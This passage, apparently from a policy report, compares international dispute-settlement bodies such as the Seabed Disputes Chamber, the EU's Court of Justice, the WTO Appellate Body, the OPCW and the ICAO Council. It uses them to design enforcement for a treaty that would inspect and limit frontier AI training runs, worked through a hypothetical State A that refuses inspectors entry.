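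- Guideline 3 sets the scope by who the parties are, without asking whether the dispute arises under international law.
- Guideline 4 says the parties should settle disputes in good faith and a spirit of cooperation, by whatever means suit the circumstances and the nature of the dispute.
- Guideline 5 says the means of settlement, "including arbitration and judicial settlement, as appropriate," should be more widely accessible.
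- Guideline 6 says arbitration and judicial settlement "shall" meet the requirements of independent and impartial adjudicators and due process.

Guideline 5 caused the sharpest disagreement. Reinisch wanted it to recommend that organizations and states make more use of arbitration and courts. Some members objected that this would rank adjudication above negotiation, contrary to existing practice and to states' freedom under the UN Charter to choose how they settle disputes. They feared that readers would take it as support for compulsory arbitration. They also doubted that judges always help the weaker side, since a lawsuit can make an imbalance worse. Others were content to encourage arbitration and courts by name. The committee compromised by mentioning arbitration and courts among other means and replacing "more widely used" with "more widely accessible". Some members were still unhappy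 that the guideline named them at all.

The objectors were right about past practice, but guideline 4 gives the founders of an AI body a good reason to choose arbitration. It makes the method depend on the nature of the dispute, and negotiations with State A could last longer than the training run.

On 29 May 2026, Fife (2026), in a statement also titled *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties*, recommended that the Commission adopt the whole set of guidelines on first reading. The committee had made only small edits to guidelines 4 and 5 and had added guidelines 7 to 12 on private parties. Fife also explained that guideline 6 says "shall", though the rest of the text mostly makes recommendations, because it restates an existing obligation. The Commission normally gives governments and organizations more than a year to comment between the first reading and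 the second, final one, so a finished text is unlikely before 2028.

### Secret evidence

To win its case, an AI body would have to show arbitrators some of what it knows, and its treaty may forbid that. Paragraph 5 of the IAEA's model lets the agency share confidential details about a state only with its Board and with staff who need them, which excludes arbitrators. An AI treaty that copied the paragraph should add arbitrators and any experts they appoint.

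For the most sensitive material, the founders could borrow from paragraph 8, which lets a state hold secret design information on its own premises as long as inspectors can return to study it. A tribunal's expert could likewise read a data centre's training logs on site without taking copies. The PCA's 2001 rules for environmental disputes go further and let a tribunal appoint a confidentiality adviser, who studies the secret file and answers the arbitrators' questions without showing it to them or to the other side. In State A's case, the arbitrators might only need to ask whether the run is above the treaty's limit. But the losing side can't check the adviser's work, so both sides should have a say in who is appointed.

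### Emergency arbitrators

Arbitrators can't issue an interim order until they are appointed. Several commercial arbitration institutions therefore appoint an emergency arbitrator within a day or two to deal with urgent requests until the full tribunal exists. The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce gives its emergency arbitrators five days to decide. The International Chamber of Commerce allows fifteen, but its 2021 rules don't provide emergency arbitrators for cases that arise from a treaty. The UN's standard commercial arbitration rules, on which the PCA based its own 1996 rules, have no emergency arbitrator, so an AI treaty would have to create one.

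States don't always comply with arbitrators' orders. In January 2015, a Stockholm emergency arbitrator ordered Ukraine to stop charging the gas company JKX a higher royalty. The order came about a week after the request, but Ukrainian courts then disagreed for years over whether to enforce it.

An AI treaty could require five people to be on call, all with security clearance and none from a state with a frontier developer. The person on duty would have five days to decide, and the order would bind both sides until the full tribunal changed it. Under a similar rule in the UN's headquarters agreement, if either side has the General Assembly ask the ICJ about a legal point during an arbitration, both must obey the tribunal's interim decision until the ICJ answers.

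### Making a state obey an award

The winner of a commercial arbitration can ask a national court to seize the loser's assets. This is difficult against a state because most state property is immune from seizure. Some treaties help enforce awards of money. The 1965 convention on investment disputes, for example, requires every member to enforce an award's financial terms like a final judgment of its own courts, although it doesn't remove the immunity of state property. No similar arrangement exists for an order to give access to a site, and a court officer could not carry out such an order if soldiers were guarding the site.

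An award also has less formal backing than an ICJ judgment, which the winner may take to the Security Council under the UN Charter. China has rejected the South China Sea award since it was issued. Enforcement would therefore depend mostly on the other members, and the treaty should state what they must do if a state ignores an award, such as halting chip exports to that state. An award would still help by giving hesitant governments a neutral decision to act on.

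### The body against State A

Suppose the founders copied paragraphs 20 to 22 of the IAEA's model and added nothing to them. The body asks for consultations on day 2, and they fail. On day 6 it requests arbitration and names its arbitrator. State A doesn't reply, so on day 36 the body can ask the president of the ICJ to appoint the second arbitrator. If that takes ten days, the second arbitrator starts work on day 46, and the two arbitrators have until day 76 to choose a chair. If they can't agree, the president has to appoint the chair too, and the tribunal might be complete on day 86. It would then have four days to hear both sides and order a pause.

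The table compares this with a treaty that names an emergency arbitrator, keeps a list of arbitrators ready and sets a deadline for the award.

| Step | IAEA clause copied | Clause written for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Body requests arbitration | Day 6 | Day 2 |
| Someone has the power to issue an order | Day 76, or day 86 if the first two can't agree on a chair | Day 3 |
| Interim order | About a week later | Day 8 |
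| Full tribunal in place | Day 76 or day 86 | Day 12 |
| Award | Day 235 at the pace of the Euratom case, day 349 at WADA's | Day 60 |

On day 8 the emergency arbitrator could order the pause and the safeguards that State B would seek from the ICJ, and have a security-cleared expert read the power meters. She wouldn't have to decide whether the site is military. The full tribunal would decide that, or rule on who gets to decide it, by day 60.

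The founders could make that question easier by borrowing another idea from the IAEA's model. Under paragraph 14, a state that wants to move nuclear material to a permitted military use must tell the agency and agree with it on how long normal inspections will stop, but the agency learns nothing classified. If an AI treaty likewise required states to declare military sites in advance, State A couldn't raise the exemption for the first time after inspectors had arrived.

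The timing of the council's decision matters too. If the treaty keeps the IAEA's exclusion and the council finds State A in breach on day 10, State A can't challenge the finding. It could also argue that the dispute over access has become a dispute about the finding, so the arbitrators no longer have jurisdiction. The body would do better to request arbitration about access alone and delay the finding until it has its interim order. Under the clause suggested above, the timing wouldn't matter.

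State A can use the same tribunal to argue that the body exceeded its powers. If the site proves to have been military, State A will want compensation for the chips that sat idle from day 8 to day 60. For a large data centre, that could be more than the body's yearly budget. The treaty should cap what the body owes when an interim order proves wrong. Otherwise, the body may be afraid to ask for one.

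State B can't join the case unless the treaty lets other members take part. The developer would need its own arbitration clause with the body, perhaps under the PCA's rules for private parties. The developer is also in less of a hurry.

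## A permanent tribunal created by the treaty

States that create a new court can decide who may appear before it. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, states, companies and an international organization can sue one another in a special chamber, and the European Commission regularly takes EU governments to the EU's court. An AI treaty could create a similar court, with a judge on call for urgent cases, such as guards turning inspectors away. But a permanent court costs money even in years without cases, and governments can stop it from working by refusing to appoint judges. The World Trade Organization's appeals court has been unable to function since December 2019 for that reason.

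### The Seabed Disputes Chamber

The Convention, which took effect in 1994, treats the minerals of the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction as the common heritage of humankind. The International Seabed Authority decides who may explore and mine there. It signs contracts with states and with companies that a member state sponsors, then checks whether they keep to the terms. An AI body that approved training runs and inspected data centres would have a similar job.

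Disputes about this work go to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which consists of eleven judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg. Every state that joins the Convention accepts the Chamber's jurisdiction. Article 187 lists the cases the Chamber can hear. ITLOS's *Contentious Proceedings before the Seabed Disputes Chamber* summarizes them, and the main ones are below.

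| Who against whom | About what | Equivalent in the worked dispute |
|---|---|---|
| State against state | The meaning or application of the seabed rules | State B against State A |
| State against the Authority, or the reverse | A breach of the seabed rules, or the Authority exceeding or misusing its powers | Body against State A; State A against the body |
| One party to a seabed contract against another | The contract, or conduct that harms the other side's interests | None, unless the developer had a contract with the body |
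| Would-be contractor against the Authority, or the reverse | Refusal of a contract, or a legal question in the negotiations | None |
| State or company against the Authority | Damage from the Authority's wrongful acts | Developer against the body |

The last row even covers leaked secrets, because the Convention makes the Authority liable if its staff disclose a company's confidential data.

Either side of a contract dispute may insist on commercial arbitration instead. But if the dispute depends on what the Convention's seabed rules mean, the arbitrators must refer that question to the Chamber. This prevents different arbitrators from interpreting the same rule differently.

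Article 189 limits what the judges can do to the Authority. They may not review how it uses its discretionary powers or substitute their judgment for the Authority's. They also may not declare its rules invalid, but they can decide that it exceeded its powers, or that applying a rule in a particular case would break a contract or the Convention. Under Article 191, the Authority's Assembly or Council can ask the Chamber for an advisory opinion on a legal question within the scope of their activities, and the judges must treat the request as urgent.

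The Chamber has given one such opinion. Nauru, a Pacific island state of about ten thousand people, wanted to sponsor a mining company but could not have paid for a serious accident. At its suggestion, the Council asked in May 2010 what a sponsoring state's legal obligations are. The judges answered unanimously on 1 February 2011. They said a sponsor must pass laws and take administrative measures to make its company comply, and is liable for damage that results from its own failure to do so. It isn't automatically liable for everything the company does. If an AI treaty set the same standard for the home states of developers, State A could defend itself against State B's lawsuit by showing that it had supervised the developer properly.

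### The first lawsuits against the Authority

The Chamber received its first lawsuit in June 2026. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, holds exploration contracts with the Authority through subsidiaries in Nauru (now officially Naoero) and Tonga. Its American subsidiary has applied to the US government for permission to mine much of the same area under a 1980 American law. The United States never joined the Convention. The applications led the Authority to open an inquiry in July 2025, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026).

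In March 2026 the Authority told the Nauruan subsidiary, Nauru Ocean Resources, that it required "specific attention to possible non-compliance". The Authority asked whether the company had helped anyone take seabed minerals outside the Convention or shared its exploration data. The company asked what procedure the Authority was following and got no real answer. On 5 June it sued, as did the Tongan subsidiary.

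The Chamber issued a unanimous order forty-three days later, in ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026). It refused to suspend the inquiry but told the Authority to follow due process, explain its procedure and its questions, and give the company a reasonable time to respond.

The Authority had argued that Article 189 barred the case because deciding whom to question was within its discretion, and that the Convention's drafters had not wanted judges to micromanage it. The judges agreed that they could not assess whether the company had complied. But they held that fair procedure is a legal duty, "extraneous to the exercise by the Authority of its discretionary powers", so they could enforce it.

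This ruling covered only interim measures. Antsygina, in *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted*, points out that the judges could still decide in the main case that they lack jurisdiction, though she thinks it unlikely. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) interprets the order as allowing contractors to challenge the Authority while it is still investigating.

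An AI inspectorate should expect the same tactic. State A or the developer could sue as soon as inspectors asked their first question. Greenpeace's Louisa Casson has called the seabed lawsuits a distraction from the company's American plans. Antsygina accepts that they are partly strategic, but doubts that a claim could be frivolous if every judge found it plausible. Both can be right, and such lawsuits would delay an AI body either way. On 29 June the Chamber's president asked the parties to do nothing that might undermine a later order. The Authority's expert commission then suspended work on the company's application to extend its contract, and resumed only about a week later, when the contract was close to expiring. A similarly vague request could delay AI inspectors by a week during a ninety-day training run.

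The order also complicates surprise inspections, because the judges said a company must be able to respond while its response can still affect the decision. An AI treaty should therefore say that inspectors may enter first and hear objections afterwards. The judges also cited a report by the Authority's secretary-general, which warned of a conflict of interest when one body both approves contracts and polices them. The AI body in the worked dispute both approves and inspects training runs, so it should give the two jobs to separate staff.

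The Chamber has no power over the United States, whose permits caused the dispute. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that the American subsidiary expects the permit process to finish by early 2027. Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that customary law still requires non-members to prevent pollution from seabed mining, and suggests that the Authority's Council request an advisory opinion. Such an opinion might embarrass the United States, but it wouldn't make the country a party to any treaty or case.

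### How the European Union sues its members

The European Union has far more experience of suing its own members. Under Article 258 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the European Commission, the EU's executive, first sends a letter to the government it suspects of breaking EU law. The government usually has two months to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission sends a reasoned opinion, which explains the breach and sets a deadline, usually another two months. The Commission can then take the case to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Article 259 lets one member state sue another after taking its complaint to the Commission.

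If a government loses and does not comply, the Commission can bring a second case under Article 260 and ask the Court to impose a lump sum, a daily payment or both. The Court can impose these in the first case only if a state has failed to notify the Commission of the national laws that put an EU directive into effect.

The Commission opened 551 new cases in 2022 and slightly fewer in 2023. Governments settle most of them before they reach the Court. The rest can take years, and the EU's auditors concluded in 2024 that the Commission still took too long to close cases. The Commission wrote to Hungary about its asylum rules in December 2015, and the Court ruled against Hungary in December 2020. In June 2024, eight and a half years after the letter, the Court ordered Hungary to pay €200 million plus €1 million for each further day it failed to comply.

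The Court can move much faster in an emergency. On 20 July 2017 the Commission asked it to stop Poland from logging in the Białowieża forest, which EU law protects. Seven days later, before hearing from Poland, the Court's vice-president ordered a halt, with an exception for threats to public safety. Poland used the exception to keep felling trees. In November the Court said it would impose a penalty of at least €100,000 a day if Poland disobeyed, and the large-scale logging then stopped. State A would probably treat a military exception the same way, so an AI court would need to define any exception in its orders narrowly.

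A daily fine doesn't always make a state comply. In May 2021 the Court ordered Poland to stop mining coal at Turów, near the Czech border, in a case the Czech government had brought twelve weeks earlier. Poland refused because the mine supplied a large power station. In September the Court fined Poland €500,000 a day, but the mine was still operating when the two governments settled in February 2022. State A might also continue its training run despite a fine if the run were worth billions to it.

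Still, the Commission did collect the money from Poland, by deducting about €68.5 million from the EU funds the country was due to receive. An AI body would have no such payments to deduct from, since its members would fund it. It would also lack the support of national courts. Judges in every EU country apply EU law and must set aside conflicting national laws, so a government that defies the EU's Court of Justice may also lose in its own courts. Leaving the EU is expensive, as Britain found, whereas a state might leave an AI organization with a year's notice and little immediate cost.

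The founders could, however, copy the Commission's independence. The Commission decides whom to sue, and governments can't vote a case down. At the Seabed Authority, the Council brings cases on the organization's behalf, according to ITLOS's *Proceedings before the Seabed Disputes Chamber*. The Council consists of thirty-six governments and has never sued anyone. It may have had little reason to, since commercial mining hasn't started, but governments are also reluctant to vote for lawsuits against each other. An AI treaty should give the power to bring cases to the head of the secretariat.

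The EU also has a procedure for false claims of military necessity. Article 346 lets a member protect its essential security interests in the arms trade, even where that conflicts with EU law. Under Article 348, the Commission or another member that thinks a state is abusing this right can skip the letter and the reasoned opinion and go straight to the Court, which rules in private. The Commission used this procedure in 1994 against Greece's trade embargo on Macedonia. The judges refused to suspend the embargo while the case was pending, partly because the political questions were difficult. The case ended without a judgment after Greece lifted the embargo. Judges may therefore be unwilling to decide a security question quickly, even when the case reaches them quickly.

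### How one government disabled a court

The World Trade Organization (WTO) once had one of the busiest international courts. A panel decided each trade dispute, and the loser could appeal to the Appellate Body, which had seven judges on four-year terms. Three of them heard each appeal. WTO members appointed each new judge by consensus, so a single objection could keep a seat empty.

The United States had complained for years that the judges missed their ninety-day deadline and invented obligations that governments had never accepted. From 2017 it blocked every appointment. Two judges' terms ended on 10 December 2019, leaving only one judge, whose term ended in November 2020.

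The loss of the Appellate Body also weakened the panels below it. A panel's ruling is not binding while an appeal is pending, so a losing government can block the ruling indefinitely by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. Indonesia did this in December 2022, days after a panel upheld the EU's complaint about Indonesia's ban on nickel ore exports. By early 2025 a group of 130 members had proposed more than eighty times that the WTO start filling the vacancies, and the United States had objected each time.

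In April 2020 the EU, China and other WTO members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. They agreed in advance to send appeals between themselves to three arbitrators drawn from a pool of ten. The arbitrators issued their first award in December 2022, after about eleven weeks, in a dispute over Colombian duties on frozen fries from Europe. More than fifty WTO members now take part, counting the EU's states separately. The United States doesn't, so the arrangement can't settle appeals in its cases.

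The simplest way for an AI treaty to prevent this kind of blockade is to elect judges by a two-thirds vote. States parties to the Law of the Sea Convention elect the judges of ITLOS this way, and those judges then choose the members of the Seabed Chamber from among themselves. The treaty itself should also keep judges in office until their successors arrive, as the ICJ's Statute does. When the Appellate Body instead relied on its own working procedures to let judges finish pending cases after their terms expired, the United States objected that only the member governments could extend a term. If a seat still stays empty for sixty days, the president of the ICJ could fill it from a list of candidates that members have already approved. The treaty should also ensure that an appeal never automatically suspends a ruling.

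These rules protect a court from one hostile member, but not if most members turn against it. After their regional tribunal ruled for white farmers against Zimbabwe, Southern African leaders suspended it in 2010 and did not renew its judges' expired terms. They later decided to limit a new tribunal to disputes between states. Governments could likewise suspend or restrict an AI chamber that upset several large members in its first years.

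### What an AI chamber would need

The statute should let the body, its member states and any developer whose data centre the body inspects appear before the tribunal. The same judges could then hear all four cases that might follow from State A's refusal, and hear the evidence only once. EU members would have to check the statute against EU law, which restricts the outside tribunals they may accept. The judges should also hear a company's home state, as the Seabed Chamber did with Nauru, because that state may know more about the site and will have to carry out any order.

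**Technical judges.** A lawyer can decide who has the authority to classify a site, but may struggle to estimate a training run's size from power readings. ITLOS can invite scientific experts to sit with its judges, but the experts don't vote. In the central division of the Unified Patent Court, which European states opened in 2023, two legally qualified judges and one technically qualified judge usually decide a case, and all three vote. This suits an AI chamber better, since technical questions will often settle its cases. It will be hard to find engineers who understand frontier training but have no financial interest in a developer or its competitors. A ban on holding shares is easy to write, but a long ban on working for a developer afterwards would discourage many of the best candidates, so two years may be a reasonable compromise.

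**Urgent access.** The founders of Euratom dealt with this problem in 1957. Under Article 81 of its treaty, if someone opposes a nuclear inspection, the Commission asks the president of the Court of Justice for an order to carry it out by compulsion. The president must decide within three days. If even that would be too slow, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the president's approval afterwards. The state must then make sure that the inspectors get in. Nobody seems to have tested the article against a determined government, and Euratom's inspections don't cover certain materials set aside for defence. An AI version would have to cover disputes about the exemption as well:

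> 1. If a Party refuses entry to inspectors, the Director-General may ask the President of the Chamber for an access order. The President shall decide within three days, if necessary before hearing the Party.
> 2. The President may grant an access order for a site that a Party claims is military, but the order shall allow only what is needed to decide whether the exemption applies and to measure computing use.
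> 3. The President may order a Party to pause a training run for up to thirty days while the Chamber considers the case.
> 4. Any affected Party or developer may ask three judges to review the order within ten days. The order remains in force during the review.

Governments would resist paragraph 2 most, because it would let outsiders into what might be a real military building, even if only to read a power meter. Some states would refuse to join on those terms. The alternative, letting each state decide which of its sites are military, would make inspections voluntary in practice.

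**Standard of review.** Copying Article 189 unchanged would give an AI body too much freedom. If the council adopted a rule defining "military site" very narrowly, State A couldn't ask the judges to strike the rule down. It could only ask them to find that applying the rule in a particular case broke the treaty. The test suggested above for arbitrators would suit the chamber better, because it leaves technical findings, such as whether a model is dangerous, to the body as long as they have a reasonable basis. If judges made those findings themselves, they would be doing the inspectorate's job with less information and fewer staff.

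**Cost.** ITLOS had registered only thirty-five cases by June 2026, almost thirty years after it opened. Its budget was roughly €10 million a year before the pandemic, so each case has cost several million euros. An AI chamber might hear even fewer cases in its early years. ITLOS saves money by employing only its president full-time and paying the other judges an annual allowance plus a fee for the days they work. A chamber of nine part-time judges with a small registry would cost even less.

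The founders could also limit the chamber to urgent orders and leave final decisions to arbitrators. ITLOS already does this for some disputes between states. On 13 October 2026, before the arbitral tribunal for the case existed, Argentina asked ITLOS to stop a British-backed oil project near the Falkland Islands, according to MercoPress' *Argentina and the UK to face off in Hamburg* (2026). Britain said it would treat any order as binding. The judges held hearings within a month and set 28 November for their decision, forty-six days after the request, according to MercoPress' *Hamburg tribunal confirms it will deliver its Sea Lion order* (2026). For a body with few members, this division of work looks like the best value. A chamber that also makes final decisions would make sense once the body had enough cases to keep it busy, because permanent judges can build up consistent rulings on questions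 such as the military exemption.

### The worked dispute before the chamber

If the treaty contains the clause above and the body's director-general applies on day 2, the president can order access by day 5. The table compares this timeline with the pace of existing courts.

| Procedure | Time taken | Day in the worked dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Euratom's compulsory inspection order | Up to 3 days | 5 |
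| The order to stop logging at Białowieża | 7 days | 9 |
| The Seabed Chamber president's request not to undermine a later order | 24 days | 26 |
| The Seabed Chamber's full order | 43 days | 45 |
| The usual EU letter and reasoned opinion, before any court case | About 4 months | About 122 |

The Białowieża figure leaves out the thirteen months between the Commission's first letter and its application to the Court. If an AI treaty required similar warnings in every case, State A could finish the training run before the body could sue. Warnings make sense when a state files a late report or an incomplete declaration, but not when it refuses to let inspectors in.

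On day 5 the president orders State A to admit two security-cleared experts, who may read the power meters and the training logs but may not copy anything. She also orders State A to pause the training run. State A asks three judges to review the order by day 15, but has to obey it in the meantime.

If the treaty followed the ITLOS statute, the order would also have the same force in State A's territory as an order of its highest court. The body could then ask State A's courts to enforce the order against the developer, which runs the building and may fear those courts more than State A's government does. Court enforcement would not help if soldiers controlled access to the building.

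The other claims could take longer. Under the Seabed Chamber's rules, each side in a case between a state and the Authority can have up to six months for each written argument, and the hearing may begin up to six months after the last one. State A's complaint that the body exceeded its powers might therefore not be heard until around day 550. Companies get a faster procedure, in which the other side has two months to file a defence. The developer could have its hearing on the leaked secrets by about day 250 if it sued on day 2 and the judges allowed no further pleadings.

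State B could bring its own case or support the body's. It would have less reason to sue than at the ICJ, because the body could request the urgent order itself.

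## Rulings and appeals inside the body

The oversight body could also rule on disputes itself. Its council would ask the accused state for an explanation, send inspectors, vote on whether the state had broken the treaty and perhaps allow an appeal. Members accept this procedure when they join, so nobody has to find a court with jurisdiction, and the early steps can take only hours. The result depends heavily on who may vote. Under a detailed 2025 draft AI treaty, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centres. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection requested by a government goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it, but no government had requested one by July 2025.

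### From a question to a finding

Most organizations that police a treaty follow roughly the same sequence. A member that doubts another's conduct asks for clarification, and many doubts end there. If the answer is unsatisfactory, inspectors visit the site and report the facts. A council of governments then votes on whether to make a non-compliance finding, a formal decision that the state broke the treaty. Under some treaties, a court, a panel or the full membership then reviews that finding.

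The OPCW, which polices the ban on chemical weapons, went through most of these steps with Syria. In April 2020 its investigators concluded that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine at the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. That July the OPCW's Executive Council voted 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions, to give Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons. The decision needed 28 votes, two-thirds of the Council's 41 members, so it would have failed with two fewer. Syria didn't comply, and in April 2021 the conference of all members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights. The members restored those rights in July 2026, after Syria's government changed, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

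The penalty was modest and came four years after the attack. Syria also could not force a review, because disputes under the Chemical Weapons Convention go to the ICJ only by mutual consent.

### The draft superintelligence agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California group that wants governments to stop companies from building AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. An Executive Council would govern the treaty's organization, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections.

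Under Article XI, which covers disputes, a member with a concern notifies the accused state, the head of the technical body and the Council. The accused state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation, but Scher and colleagues chose a shorter period because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even five days may be too long.

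If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the member can ask the Council to adjudicate. The Council may hold closed technical sessions and have the technical body gather documents. If it finds a violation, it can:

- require more monitoring of the state's AI activities, or restrict them
- require the state to give up AI hardware
- call for sanctions
- recommend "Protective Actions", which range up to military strikes

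Article II makes a violation easier to prove. If the Council establishes that a state allowed unauthorized AI development above the treaty's limits, it must assume that the aim was superintelligence, so it does not have to prove the purpose of the work.

Under Article X, any member with credible information may request an inspection of a suspected site. Once the Council calls for the inspection, the state has 24 hours to open the site, and during that time officials may watch the building and search people and vehicles leaving it. The Council may order at most twenty such inspections a year in any one country. The inspected state and the requesting state must both approve the inspectors. The technical body would keep lists of approved names, but the treaty should require states to approve them in advance, because otherwise the inspected state could reject each inspector on arrival.

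These deadlines bind only the accused state. Article XI sets no date by which the Council must rule, and it provides no appeal.

### A council of two

The Council's first members would be the United States and China, and Article X requires them to agree on every inspection. Article III extends the same rule to all "proactive" Council decisions, a word the draft doesn't define. A finding of violation probably counts as proactive, since it can lead to sanctions. If the members can't agree, they do nothing. Each can also veto the technical body's decisions, and neither article requires an accused member to abstain.

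Suppose State A is the United States or China. It can vote against the inspection, the finding and any penalty, and it can do the same for an ally. The procedure works well only if State A is some other country and the two powers agree about it. Scher and colleagues say that most frontier AI development happens in these two countries, so the Council would be weakest against the states most able to carry out a prohibited run.

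They chose this design because they think no AI agreement would work without both countries, and because a small Council can change the rules quickly. They also expect each power to check the other with its own intelligence services. The technical body would pass everything it learned to both, unfiltered, and members would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote sensing. Two rivals might well trust this more than any vote. But it leaves them without a shared procedure for deciding who is right, and State B would have no say.

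Enlarging the Council, which the draft allows, would make the problem worse unless the voting rule changed too, because every new member would get a veto.

An accused member could also put financial pressure on the body, since only Council members would pay for its regular budget. The OPCW is vulnerable to missed payments even though 193 member states share its costs. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States hadn't paid, and might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. An AI body funded equally by two members could lose half its income if it accused one of them.

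The obvious fix is to stop an accused member from voting, but this requires a larger council. The Permanent Court of International Justice applied the no-voting rule in 1925 to a border dispute between Britain and Turkey over Mosul, now in Iraq. It advised the League of Nations Council, which had to decide the dispute unanimously, not to count the two states' votes, because nobody can be judge in his own suit. In a council of two, the rule would leave the accuser to judge its rival alone, and if the accuser also had to abstain, nobody could vote. With perhaps fifteen members, at least thirteen could still vote in a dispute between two states.

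*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier draft treaty, also proposed a limit of 10^24 operations, but it has no council. Under its Article XII, states in a dispute "shall consult together" and settle it by negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose. Other articles commit them only to negotiate later about an enforcement agency and access for independent evaluators. Governments might sign such a treaty sooner because it commits them to so little. But State A could comply with Article XII just by holding meetings until day 90.

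### Inspections that need votes to stop them

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a "challenge inspection" goes ahead unless its opponents win a vote to cancel it. *Article IX* lets any member demand one at any place in another member's territory, including a military base. The OPCW's director-general checks that the request is complete and starts preparing immediately. The Executive Council then has twelve hours to cancel the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

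Cancelling the inspection takes three-quarters of all the Council's members, or thirty-one votes. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part, so if both have seats, thirty-one of the other thirty-nine members must vote to cancel. An abstention has the same effect as a vote for the inspection. Under the 2025 AI draft, a Council member that wanted to protect State A would only need to withhold its agreement.

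The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* requires that the accused state get at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach its border. The state must take them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival. If the two sides disagree about where the edge is, they can negotiate for up to 72 more hours. The inspectors must be inside the site within 108 hours of arriving in the country. The team may not include nationals of either state in the dispute.

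The state may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It can cover equipment, put papers away and limit inspectors to a sample of rooms they choose. It may not use these rights to hide a breach, and if it refuses full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way.

Two of these rules would be dangerous in an AI treaty. One lets the state log off its computers and turn off data displays, which is harmless in a chemical plant but could hide all the evidence in a data centre. The other has inspectors watch the site's exits for vehicles, but a copy of a model can leave through a fibre-optic cable. An AI treaty should require the state to keep its training logs and network records from the moment it receives the request.

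After the inspection, the Council considers whether the state broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request inspections. An accuser that abused this right may have to pay part of the cost. This seems to protect states from harassment better than a limit of twenty inspections a year, which a country with hundreds of data centres could reach while most of them remained unchecked.

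**No member had requested a challenge inspection** since the convention took effect in 1997, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members have still accused each other of violations. In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but never asked for an inspection. In its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (November 2026), Britain's Department for Energy Security & Net Zero accused Russia of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine and called for an OPCW inquiry to identify those responsible. Members have generally preferred special missions over challenge inspections, and the OPCW has sent such missions to Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere.

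Governments do sometimes use the milder clarification procedure. France and other members made a joint request in March 2026, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (dated 4 May 2026)* (2026). The convention gives an accused state ten days to answer, but France was still writing to the Council about the request sixty days later.

A government that demands an inspection may have to reveal some of its intelligence, and it looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. It may also expect a demand in return. OPCW staff don't face the same risks, but they can't act alone. The director-general reminded members in OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) that his staff cannot initiate an investigation. An AI treaty should give its inspectorate that power:

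> An inspection requested by a Party or by the Director-General shall proceed unless three-quarters of the Council votes within twelve hours to stop it. Neither the requesting Party nor the Party to be inspected may vote.

Scher and colleagues already give their director-general a similar power over technical rules. In an emergency, she can lower the limit on training runs immediately, and the change lasts thirty days unless the Council extends it. If she can change what every member may do for a month, she should also be able to send an inspection team to one building.

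Inspectors also need visas and flight permits. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the OPCW's 193 members had not designated airports or other entry points for inspectors, and 107 had given no information on radio frequencies. Twenty had either not replied about visas or given incomplete answers. An AI body should settle these details with each state when it joins, because a missing visa could delay an inspection as much as a vote could.

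### The aviation council and its appeals

The Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency in Montreal, is the best-known example of a council that acts as a court. Under Article 84 of ICAO's founding treaty, the 1944 Chicago Convention, any member state may ask the Council to decide a dispute that negotiation has failed to settle. Council members that are parties to the dispute may not vote. The losing state can appeal to the ICJ, or to an arbitral tribunal if its opponent agrees, and must give notice within sixty days.

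In June 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft, and that October Qatar brought a case against them before the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization. They replied that the real dispute was about Qatar's alleged support for terrorism, which an aviation body had no power to judge. In June 2018 the Council rejected their objection by 23 votes to 4, with six abstentions. Three of the four objecting states sat on the thirty-six-member Council but could not vote. The Council voted by secret ballot, without discussing the case or giving reasons.

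The four states appealed to the ICJ. Two years later, in July 2020, the judges unanimously rejected the appeal and held by fifteen votes to one that the Council could hear Qatar's complaint. In a parallel judgment, they rejected a second appeal under a related treaty on transit flights. The judges reasoned that the Council may consider matters outside aviation if deciding an aviation dispute requires it. An AI council could rely on this reasoning if State A argued that a military building was outside its jurisdiction.

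The four states had also complained that the Council's procedure was unfair. The Court held that the procedure was not fundamentally unfair, since the appeal raised a legal question that the judges could answer for themselves. But it wanted the Council to give the legal and factual reasons for its future decisions. When the boycott ended in January 2021, the Council still hadn't ruled on whether it was legal.

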